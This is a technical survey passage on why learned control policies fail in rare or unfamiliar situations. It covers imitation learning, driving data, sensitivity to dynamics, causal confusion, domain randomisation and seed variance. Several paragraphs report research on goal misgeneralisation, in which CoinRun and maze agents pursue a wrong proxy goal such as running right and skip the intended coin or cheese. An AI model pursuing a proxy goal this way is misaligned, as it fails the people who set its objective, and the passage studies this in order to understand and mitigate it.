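One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Training on more laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and covered nearly the same states. DAgger added about one lap of data per round, from states the learned policy itself reached. The kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

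DAgger is dangerous to use on real roads, because an unfinished policy has to drive into bad situations before the expert can label them. It also targets situations that the policy's own mistakes create, so if a child runs into the road once in ten million trips, DAgger's recordings will contain that event about as rarely as the expert's do.

When actions are continuous, as in steering, a learned action almost never matches the expert's exactly. Nearly every action then counts as a mistake under the definition above, and the bound becomes useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure the size of the errors instead. They prove that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away. At 10% growth per step, a one-millimetre error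 would exceed five metres after 90 steps.

The proof uses two systems whose expert recordings don't contain enough information to tell them apart. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, so a learner that copies the recordings closely has to get one of them wrong. The result applies to policies whose actions vary smoothly with the current state, apart from random noise that doesn't depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the learner's errors don't explode if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states.

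Developers can collect data from a wider range of situations without querying the expert repeatedly, as DAgger does. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the expert has to correct the resulting deviations. They prove that, under their assumptions, this prevents errors from growing exponentially. On a simulated running robot, it worked about as well as more elaborate methods that query the expert repeatedly. If the system is stable on its own, the policy can also prevent exponential growth by choosing several actions at a time and carrying them out before observing again. This is good evidence that compounding errors are fixable. But the noise creates only small deviations from ordinary behaviour, so a car trained this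 way learns to correct a drift but not to deal with an overturned lorry.

### The case for more data

Collecting more data gives developers more examples of rare events that occur at a fixed frequency. For instance, 300 million episodes would contain about 300 occurrences of a one-in-a-million event. There is also plenty of driving to record. According to figures in Liu and Feng's 2022 version, Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year and have about six million reported crashes. But recordings of human drivers show the situations that humans get into, and a learned policy makes different mistakes. For those mistakes, ordinary recordings may help as little as the extra laps did in the racing game.

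Scale improves driving in general, but unevenly. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that networks that turn camera images directly into driving decisions scaled effectively only when data and network size grew together. The effect of scale also differed considerably between keeping a lane, changing lanes and turning. Open-loop tests check the policy's outputs against a recording, while closed-loop tests let the policy drive, so its errors affect what it sees next. In the study, good open-loop results did not carry over directly to closed-loop driving, which is what one would expect if errors compound. This gap may not be permanent, since *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites another 2025 scaling study, by Baniodeh and colleagues, that found the two kinds of test more closely aligned.

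Choosing data carefully seems to help more than adding it at random. *What Probing Reveals* also cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios worked better than sampling scenarios randomly. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides driving data into domains, estimates how much each would improve the test scores, and repeatedly adds data from the most useful one. The method beat a range of alternatives with up to 80% less data. But the score it improved combines several measures of how well a car follows driving rules, and the gain could come entirely from common situations. The result is therefore strong evidence that selecting data helps overall, but only weak evidence that it helps in rare situations.

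*OpenLongTail* (2026) presents a method for converting videos from varied sources into the multi-camera footage that a driving policy needs. Adding the converted footage improved closed-loop driving in rare situations with unusual vehicles, cyclists and complex intersections. The source of the videos mattered. The NVIDIA collection had many of these situations, while the added Waymo videos had few or none and showed more standard intersections with regular lanes. The improvements were reported for a selection of representative scenes, so they don't show how much the overall failure rate fell.

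Targeted collection is also limited, because somebody has to know which cases to target. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on an online forum, argues that fixing problems as they come up can't eliminate rare failures. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a new kind of failure, the essay counts a trillion places where problems can occur. That figure counts every ordering separately and allows repeats; there are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six. Each fix would remove one of these places, and fixing the frequent failures would also remove the warning signs of worse ones.

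A reader of the essay objected that a large number of possible failures doesn't make any of them likely, and that real failures often have simple causes, such as software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. The objection is sound for cars that still fail often. For cars that rarely fail, it depends on how many of the remaining failures share a cause, because fixing a shared cause also prevents failures that nobody has seen yet.

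People don't need an example of every rare situation. Liu and Feng point out that humans typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, which is far too little time to meet most of the dangers on the road. Drivers can handle a new situation because they can tell which of its differences from a familiar one call for different driving. A learned policy that could do the same would need far fewer rare examples.

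## Too much or too little sensitivity to how the environment behaves

A driver should slow down when a dry road turns icy, but drive as before when grey asphalt turns red. Some learned policies drive on ice exactly as they drove on dry asphalt, and others fail when only the road's colour has changed.

A contextual Markov decision process describes such changes as a family of environments indexed by parameters, such as road friction, traffic density and the delay before sensor readings reach the policy. One setting of all the parameters is a context, written c. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition in which every context has the same states and actions, but the dynamics, rewards and starting states may differ. A probability distribution specifies how often each context occurs.

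Benjamins and colleagues call a policy's regret, averaged over all contexts, its optimality gap. A policy that fails only on ice has a small optimality gap if ice is rare.

One rule is sometimes best in every context, but Benjamins and colleagues show that this isn't possible when two contexts share a state in which the best actions differ. In their smallest example, one action leads to a reward of 10 in one context and a reward of 1 in another. A policy that observes only the state has to choose badly in one of them, so it also needs information about the context.

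### Defining over- and under-sensitivity

Let D(c, c′) be how much a policy's behaviour changes between contexts c and c′, and let D*(c, c′) be how much the best policy's behaviour changes. Behaviour means what the agent does in the environment, such as the speed and path of a car. The network's parameters stay the same.

A policy is over-sensitive if D is much larger than D* and its performance collapses as a result. Doyle's controller is over-sensitive because a slightly stronger actuator can make the system unstable, whereas a more robust controller would hardly react. A policy is under-sensitive if D is much smaller than D*, so that it keeps behaving the same way when the change requires different behaviour. An example is an agent that follows a memorised route into the lava after somebody has moved the bridge.

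Braking shows how the same fault can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. If we ignore reaction time, a car at speed v on a road with friction μ needs a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

to stop, where g is 9.81 m/s². A friction of 0.8 is typical of dry asphalt, and 0.3 is closer to packed snow.

| Speed | Friction 0.8 | Friction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (highway) | 57 m | 153 m |
| 10 m/s (town) | 6 m | 17 m |

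Suppose a policy always stays 60 metres behind the car ahead, and that car hits something and stops instantly. In town, the policy's car stops with more than 40 metres to spare, whether the road is dry or slippery. On a dry highway it stops with less than three metres to spare, and on a slippery highway it hits the other car at about 84 km/h. The policy is under-sensitive to friction at both speeds, because it never adjusts its gap. But a tester who drove it only in town would see no crashes and might conclude that it can handle snow.

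A graph of regret against friction would show the difference. At 30 m/s, regret is near zero on dry asphalt and jumps when friction falls below about 0.76, because the car can no longer stop within 60 metres. It falls again when friction is close to zero, because no policy could then stop a moving car. At 10 m/s, regret doesn't jump until friction falls to about 0.08.

An over-sensitive policy has a regret curve that is low at the value it trained on and rises steeply on both sides, even where the best possible return barely changes. But the curve doesn't always show which fault a policy has. High regret on ice could come from a car that ignored the ice or from one that braked too hard and spun, so the tester also has to look at what the car did.

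Benjamins and colleagues did something similar with a simulated pendulum. They trained an agent at the default settings and then varied one parameter at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default value. Changing the range of starting angles or starting speeds made almost no difference, but changing gravity or the pendulum's length caused severe failures. The agent also did badly when the maximum speed was below 0.7 times the default, but this problem disappeared abruptly above that value. They measured return rather than regret, so some of the poor results may come from settings where no agent could succeed.

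### How much a small error in the dynamics can cost

Gilbert and colleagues point out that a policy can be optimal in the environment its designers specified but not suit the real one. The simulation lemma bounds how much return a policy can lose if the real dynamics differ slightly from those in training. Lobel and Parr (2024) state the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1 in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

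For each state, take the two probabilities of every possible next state, one from each environment, and add up the absolute differences. This sum is the L1 distance, which runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of probability in the wrong place. (Some authors use the half itself, which changes the formula by a factor of two.) If the distance is at most ε_T in every state, and the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R, then the policy's expected returns V and V̂ in the two environments satisfy

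|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and it is also the largest possible return. It appears squared in the last term because an error can happen on any step and can lose all the remaining return. The bound for behaviour cloning contains T² for the same reason.

Suppose the rewards are the same in both environments and 1% of the probability is in the wrong place at each step, so that ε_T is 0.02.

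| γ | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At ten actions a second, the last row corresponds to a horizon of 100 seconds. The lemma's bound on the loss is then ten times the largest possible return, which is too large to be informative.

Part of this weakness comes from the proof. The usual argument adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, and over a long horizon the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. This gives a tighter bound:

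|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

No better bound is possible from the same assumptions. For example, a car might get a reward of 1 for every step it stays on the road. In the simulator it never leaves the road, but in reality it has a 1% chance of sliding off at each step and can't get back. Its loss equals the bound. So over a long horizon, a small error in the dynamics can destroy most of the return. The loss is smaller if the car can recover.

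Lobel and Parr also show that if a policy has the highest return in the wrong environment, its regret in the real one is at most twice the bound.

The lemma is of little use for the braking example because its distance measure ignores how far apart the next states are. If the physics contains no randomness and lower friction leaves the car one centimetre further along than predicted, the predicted and actual next-state distributions don't overlap, so ε_T is 2, the same as for an error of a hundred metres. Other bounds account for the distance between next states and suit physical systems better. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives another variant that replaces the largest error in any state with the average error over the training data. This variant needs an extra term for how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data, so the guarantee weakens when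 the policy reaches states outside that data.

### Attending to the wrong cue

Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that merely accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake.

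Testing on recordings held back from training would not reveal the fault, because the light accompanies braking in those too. But when the network drives, it brakes only in response to a light that stays off until it brakes. The policy is too sensitive to the light and not sensitive enough to pedestrians. Covering the dashboard would improve its driving, even though that removes information.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the dashboard thought experiment on five simulated tasks. They gave some policies the previous action as an extra input. In Atari games, this was a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the policies with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better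 but played worse.

The researchers also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it covered only about half as much distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the difference in distance is stronger evidence.

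A policy can easily come to rely on past actions as a cue, because people rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. A car waiting at a red light is almost always still waiting a tenth of a second later. The policy can then repeat its previous action instead of responding to the scene, a fault that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Misleading cues can also come from the way people set up the demonstrations. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. It may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl, and then fail when somebody moves the bowl.

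More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they contain the cue as well. De Haan and colleagues propose breaking the association by acting. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. On two of the tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. However, the researchers had planted the misleading cue, and real camera images aren't divided into separate inputs. *GABRIL* (2025), which still describes causal confusion as a common problem, uses recordings of where people look to guide the network towards the relevant parts of an image.

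### Experiments with changed dynamics

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested how policies cope with changes in the physics of six simulated tasks. Each task had a default version, a version that drew its parameters at random from a range around the defaults, and an extreme version that drew them from outside that range. For a one-legged hopping robot, the default friction was 0.8, the range was 0.5 to 1.1, and the extreme values were as low as 0.2 and as high as 1.4. The researchers trained each policy for 15,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000.

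The first column of results below is for training and testing on the default version. Interpolation means training and testing within the random range. Extrapolation combines three tests under conditions the policy had not seen in training.

| Algorithm and task | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, all six tasks | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO, all six tasks | 78% | 71% | 48% |
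| PPO, hopping robot | 86% | 40% | 10% |

These are success rates for two standard algorithms. The researchers chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The size of the drop therefore partly reflects their choice, and some extreme settings may be hard for any policy.

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 policies per condition and tested each 20 times. For PPO on a two-legged walking robot, random noise in the actions lowered the average return from 3,679 to 920 at the highest noise level listed. Changes in mass, wind, friction and gravity lowered it from 3,725 to 2,462. Among seven variants of PPO, those with higher training returns were less robust on most tasks. Seven points are few for a correlation, but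 like Doyle's result, this one suggests that tuning a policy closely to one environment can use up its margin for error.

More recent policies still have these problems. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, trained policies to steer, brake and accelerate along a planned path and tested them in a detailed driving simulator. Every policy completed a 2.8-kilometre racetrack on dry asphalt. When the researchers added seven patches of ice, policies trained only on asphalt lost control after 19% to 40% of the track, on average, while policies also trained on ice got through 59% and 83%. The planned path was the fastest recorded lap of the track, and nobody knows whether any policy could follow it at that speed over ice, so some of the shortfall may not be regret.

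*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 policies that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. Each policy ran on 8,000 pairs of episodes. The episodes in a pair were identical until the researchers changed one thing in one of them. The changes lowered success rates by 11 to 26 percentage points, and even the least affected policy failed in 21% of the cases it solved without the change.

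Shifting the camera leaves every object in place, so the best policy would move the arm almost exactly as before. One policy, X-VLA, was over-sensitive to the shift. Its success rate was 68% with the usual camera position, but when the episode began with the camera already shifted, the rate dropped steeply, to 36% at a quarter of the full shift and 1% at the full shift. The task was still possible at the full shift, since the success rate of another policy, HiMem-WAM, fell only from 73% to 69%.

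Moving the target object does call for a different movement, and it caused the largest loss for 11 of the 14 policies, which suggests that they were not sensitive enough to the change. HiMem-WAM, which coped well with changes to the camera, lost 40 points on average when the researchers moved the target or the place where it had to go. This may be partly because these policies choose several actions at a time and carry out some of them before observing the scene again. But the researchers tested four of the policies with different intervals between observations, and no interval eliminated the loss.

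### Training across varied simulators

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's parameters between training episodes, such as mass, friction, motor strength, sensor noise and delay. Training maximises the policy's average return across all these variations. Designers use it mainly because a simulator never matches a real machine exactly. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), for example, a policy trained without randomisation stayed upright in simulation about as well as the paper's other policies, but policies trained that way made the real bicycle vibrate strongly and fall over at once.

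Randomisation can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose friction varies between 0.3 and 0.8 during training, the policy can't observe it, and an obstacle may appear 60 metres ahead. A car can stop in time from about 31 m/s on dry asphalt, but only from about 19 m/s at a friction of 0.3. If the penalty for crashing is large enough and slippery episodes are common enough, the policy with the highest average return drives at 19 m/s everywhere. It no longer crashes on slippery roads, but it drives 40% slower than necessary on dry ones. It is still under-sensitive to friction, because it behaves the same way on every surface. If slippery episodes are rare, driving fast may give a higher average return despite the crashes.

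Measurements on robots fit this account. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges of randomisation for a walking humanoid. The humanoid's typical error in matching the requested forward speed was 0.35 m/s with a narrow range, 0.20 m/s with an intermediate one and 0.27 m/s with a wide one. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found a similar pattern on several simulated tasks, where narrow randomisation often improved performance under changed dynamics but wider ranges could undo the improvement.

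Making a policy less sensitive doesn't always make its normal performance much worse. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy balanced a pole on a cart while also choosing how long to wait between control updates. When the mass was 30% lower than in training, the interval between updates fell by 37%, and a safety filter intervened about 14% of the time. Randomising the mass by up to 40% in either direction during training removed this sensitivity with almost no loss of normal performance. Randomisation probably reduces performance only slightly when nearly the same behaviour works across the whole range, and much more when different contexts need different actions in the same state.

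Benjamins and colleagues trained one agent to balance poles of 64 different lengths without giving it the length, and trained a specialist for each length. The general agent completed about 40% fewer episodes than the specialists. Some of that gap may come from the difficulty of learning 64 tasks at once rather than from any conflict between them.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the real machine as accurately as is practical and randomising only what remains uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a wide randomisation range helps little if training almost never draws values near the true one. For example, a policy trained on friction between 0.3 and 0.8 could still have had almost no training near 0.3.

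Policies can also fail when a property of the environment, such as an object's mass, falls outside the range covered in training. *IMPACT* (2026) tested robot policies that had learned to handle objects by imitation. Demonstrations with a wider range of masses made a standard policy more robust, but its success rate still fell for heavy objects, especially above 8 kilograms, where it had no training data. The paper's own method, which uses an internal model to predict the effects of forces, kept its success rate high across all the masses tested, so the decline isn't inevitable.

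### Inferring the dynamics from recent experience

A policy that can estimate the road's friction doesn't have to drive as if every road were slippery. Half a second of full braking slows a car by 3.9 m/s at a friction coefficient of 0.8, but only by 1.5 m/s at 0.3. A policy with a memory of its recent actions and their effects can use this difference to decide how much room it needs.

RL², one of the methods that Packer and colleagues tested, does this with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network receives its previous action and reward along with the current state. Training keeps the same context for several episodes before drawing a new one, so information about the dynamics remains useful across those episodes. Other methods estimate the parameters explicitly. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes policies that train with the simulator's true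 parameter values but must estimate them during use.

RL² was hard to train. Combined with A2C, it succeeded in only 46% of default episodes across the six tasks, against 78% for A2C with an ordinary network. It did work on a pendulum task, succeeding in almost 100% of episodes within its training range, and its extrapolation score was 82%. This is an old result from small networks, but there is a simple reason to expect worse performance outside the training range. Suppose a driving policy trained on friction between 0.3 and 0.8 meets a road with a friction of 0.1. If it assumes the lowest friction from training, it leaves 153 metres to stop at highway speed when it needs 459, and would hit a stationary car at about 24 m/s.

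Even correct information about the context can make a policy perform worse. Gu and colleagues gave some of their ice-trained policies a label for the surface, asphalt or ice. One policy completed 83% of the track without the label but only 29% with it. The researchers suggest that the label made the policy rely on how ice behaved in the training simulator, which was only an approximation, whereas policies without it had to respond to the car's actual sideways movement and rotation. Another policy, trained in a different simulator, lost only five percentage points, so the size of the effect depends on the training simulator. Benjamins and colleagues found that adding the context to the observations clearly helped a simulated walker in a fluid of varying thickness but made little difference on the pendulum.

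Inferring friction also takes time. At 30 m/s, a car covers about 15 metres during half a second of braking, and before it brakes it may have no evidence of friction at all. The usual definition of a contextual environment avoids this difficulty by assuming that the context is fixed or changes slowly, but a patch of ice violates that assumption. After an hour on dry asphalt, all of a policy's recent experience is evidence of good grip until the car reaches the ice, so the policy has to keep more distance than its friction estimate alone would justify.

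## How accidents of training decide what a policy does in unfamiliar situations

A policy trained only on dry roads earns the same return in training whether it would brake early or late on ice. Its behavior on ice therefore depends partly on details of the training run that could easily have been different.

One accident of training is the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. It usually determines the network's initial parameters, the agent's exploratory moves and the order of the training data. Other accidents are when the developers stop training, the simulator's default settings, the choice of software library and coincidences in the training levels.

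### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In one of their examples, an epidemic forecast, each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. Infections then grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine this difference but not β and D separately.

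Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 a day. An infection rate of 0.3 with a duration of 10 days fits the data, and so does an infection rate of 0.7 with a duration of two days. The share of the population infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln βD) / (βD),

which is about 30% for the first pair and less than 5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues got widely different forecasts from the same data by changing only the value of D from which the fitting program started.

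They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They also ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated images, the copies averaged 19.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

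The spread was much smaller on some other tests, such as 0.3 points on images with altered brightness, and all of the networks did badly on pixelated images. The experiment shows that a seed can affect behaviour in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, but it tested classifiers rather than policies and didn't measure rare disasters.

Some faults appear in every training run because they improve the score on ordinary cases. A network that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs may rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions, much as the driving network relied on the dashboard light. In an underspecified problem, however, a network without the fault would score just as well, and another training run might produce such a network.

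### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a test of how well agents cope with new levels. The program can generate any number of levels, but by default the character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right in each one. Since the coin is the only reward, "collect the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earn the same return in every level.

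In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout, so Leike and colleagues would classify this as a robustness problem.

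The agents collected many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent came across it in 55.5%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving right after missing one.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to find out what their agents were heading for. The agent ran straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. The policy had therefore learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

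The agents ignored the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also handled coins placed elsewhere. But Langosco and colleagues found that an agent needed more variety in a maze, where it controlled a mouse that had to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and when they let it appear in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

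Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why the share of varied levels in training matters. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. Pursuing the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so it lowers the average return by at most α. If training stops within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. That policy may then fail in most levels once the coin's position varies.

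The theorem shows only that training can end with the wrong goal. In the experiments, agents trained in the ordinary way needed about 10% of levels to be varied to learn the right goal in two tasks, and 1% in a third, so the 2% from CoinRun isn't a general rule. Agents probably tend to learn the easier rule, and running right is easier to learn than finding a coin.

### Not knowing which environment it is

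*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that shows where the otters are. After enough practice in a few zoos, it can read their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have been better.

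The robot can see the whole map, but its training doesn't settle what the map means. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as uncertainty about which environment the robot is in. Let P(M | D) be the probability of environment M given the training data D. If these probabilities are right, the expected return of a policy π in a new situation is

J_new(π) = Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π),

where the sum runs over all environments that fit the data and J_M(π) is the policy's expected return in M. Ordinary training instead maximises return in the training levels, where the agent can learn the right answer for each one.

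One proof uses two environments, which could represent a car approaching roadworks with an unfamiliar sign. In environment A, the left lane is open and the right lane is blocked. In environment B, the reverse is true. The training data fit both environments equally well. Taking the open lane gives a reward of 1, taking the blocked lane gives −2, and stopping gives 0.

| Action | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
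|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Right lane | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car that can't tell from an unfamiliar sign which lane is open should stop, even though stopping isn't the best action whichever lane is open. If the sign in every training level made it clear which lane was open, stopping always lost a point, so the policy learned not to stop. At the unfamiliar sign it will pick a lane, and which one it picks may depend on the random seed used in training.

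An agent can also learn from its first mistake if that mistake isn't fatal. Ghosh and colleagues used DQN to train an agent to name the item of clothing in each of 10,000 pictures. It had up to 20 guesses per picture and lost a point for each wrong one. The agent learned to always give the same answer to the same picture, so on a new picture it was either right at once or repeated the same mistake until it ran out of guesses. Two other agents did equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely.

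Suppose one label has a 90% chance of being right and another has a 10% chance. An agent that repeats its first guess loses 0.1 × 20 = 2 points on average, and its CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes is −20. An agent that switches to the second label loses only 0.1 points on average, and its CVaR is −1. If the agent can't remember its earlier guesses, its best policy is to choose labels at random in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, here 75% and 25%, which gives an average loss of about 0.6 points.

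### Seeds, simulators and software

Researchers have known for years that the same training procedure can produce different results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) trained ten agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using an algorithm called TRPO and changing only the random seed. When the agents were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will make the groups look very different by chance, so the experiment is more useful as a warning about averages of five runs than as a measure of how much seeds matter. Results also depended on the software. With networks of the same size, three implementations of TRPO had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on this robot.

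*GzDRL* (2026) isolates the effect of the seed more cleanly. Researchers trained ten agents on a simulated hovering task and varied only the seed. The learning curves of the five agents that shared a seed coincided, while those of the five with different seeds spread widely.

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared five popular implementations of PPO in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They gave all five the same settings and trained five agents with each on 56 Atari games. Three implementations beat a professional human tester in half of their runs. The other two did so in fewer than 15%, probably because of serious bugs.

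The three better implementations still differed significantly in nine games, though about three of 56 games would differ by chance at the 5% threshold. A default setting in the simulator explained three of the nine differences. One implementation used a library that allowed longer episodes, and its agents averaged about 2.1 million points in Atlantis, compared with 0.9 million for the other two. With the same time limit as the others, its agents averaged 0.85 million. Some of the original gap may have come from having more time to score rather than from a different policy.

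Hundal and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of which training settings work best, using a different implementation of the same algorithm. Two of the three conclusions they checked no longer held.

The order in which a policy sees its training data can affect its performance even over a single update. Jabs and colleagues took a trained policy, updated it separately on many small batches of data, and measured the return of each resulting policy. For a simulated walking robot trained with PPO, these returns had a standard deviation of about 800. Performance can also depend on when training stops. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on only 50 mazes, its return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy.

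Some systems vary less than this. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports on language models that learned to write code by reinforcement learning. The standard deviation between seeds was less than 0.5 percentage points for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 for smaller models. The mix of failures, such as wrong answers and programs that used too much time or memory, was also similar across seeds. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes seed variance as small for agents that learned to reach goals from recorded data. The variances were between 0.001 and 0.006, which correspond to standard deviations of about 3 to 8 percentage points in the success rate. That is large for a system that should almost never fail, even if it may be small when comparing algorithms.

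Some apparent differences between seeds are just luck in testing. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same trained policies twice on a robot arm, and the number of successes out of ten changed by two on average.

Most of this evidence concerns averages. Henderson and colleagues measured mean return, and Hundal and colleagues measured mean reward over the last 100 training episodes. *GzDRL* tested each policy on only 20 episodes, too few to reveal a rare failure. Jabs and colleagues came closest to measuring a tail, because they measured the spread of returns after an update, which shows how often an update produces a bad policy. But they didn't compare the worst episodes of one policy with those of another.

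Common ways of reporting results can also hide bad runs. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 30 seeds per condition but summarises the results by their median and middle half. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a recommended average that discards the best and worst quarters of runs. These summaries are useful for comparing algorithms because one freak run can't change the result much, but they would barely show it if one run in ten produced a dangerous policy. There is good evidence that seeds and software change average performance, but much less direct evidence of how they change the rate of rare disasters.

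### Selecting the best run or combining several

When training runs produce different policies, choosing the one that scores best in ordinary situations is a poor way to find one that handles unfamiliar situations well. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, all with similar accuracy on British people. Their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135.

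*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that learned to reach goals on an 8-by-8 grid. Success rates in the final evaluation ranged from 26% to 67% across seeds. One run succeeded in 46% of training episodes and reached 53% in the evaluation, while another rose from 39% to 67%. Two runs with low training success rates, 27% and 30%, both reached only 30% in the evaluation. Training success rates therefore helped identify weak runs but not the best one.

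Developers can instead select policies by their results on stress tests, but these tests cover only situations that somebody has thought of. In a mathematical analysis of a simple neural network, D'Amour and colleagues show that a small shift in the inputs can triple one network's error while hardly affecting another network that scores the same on ordinary inputs. Which shift is harmful depends on the network's random initial parameters, so a fixed set of stress tests may reveal one network's weakness and miss another's.

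Rare failures also make policies hard to compare. If one policy crashes on one trip in 10,000 and another on one in 100,000, testing each on 1,000 trips will usually produce no crashes. Better methods of estimating failure rates can help, and a later section covers one for ranking 50 training checkpoints.

Developers can also combine policies into an ensemble. If three policies each choose wrongly in 1% of situations, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong in about 0.03%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong in 1%. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation was consistent across seeds, so an ensemble of their agents would still run past the coin. Choosing among the agents wouldn't help much either, because their shared problem was the position of the coin in the training levels, which doesn't depend on the seed.

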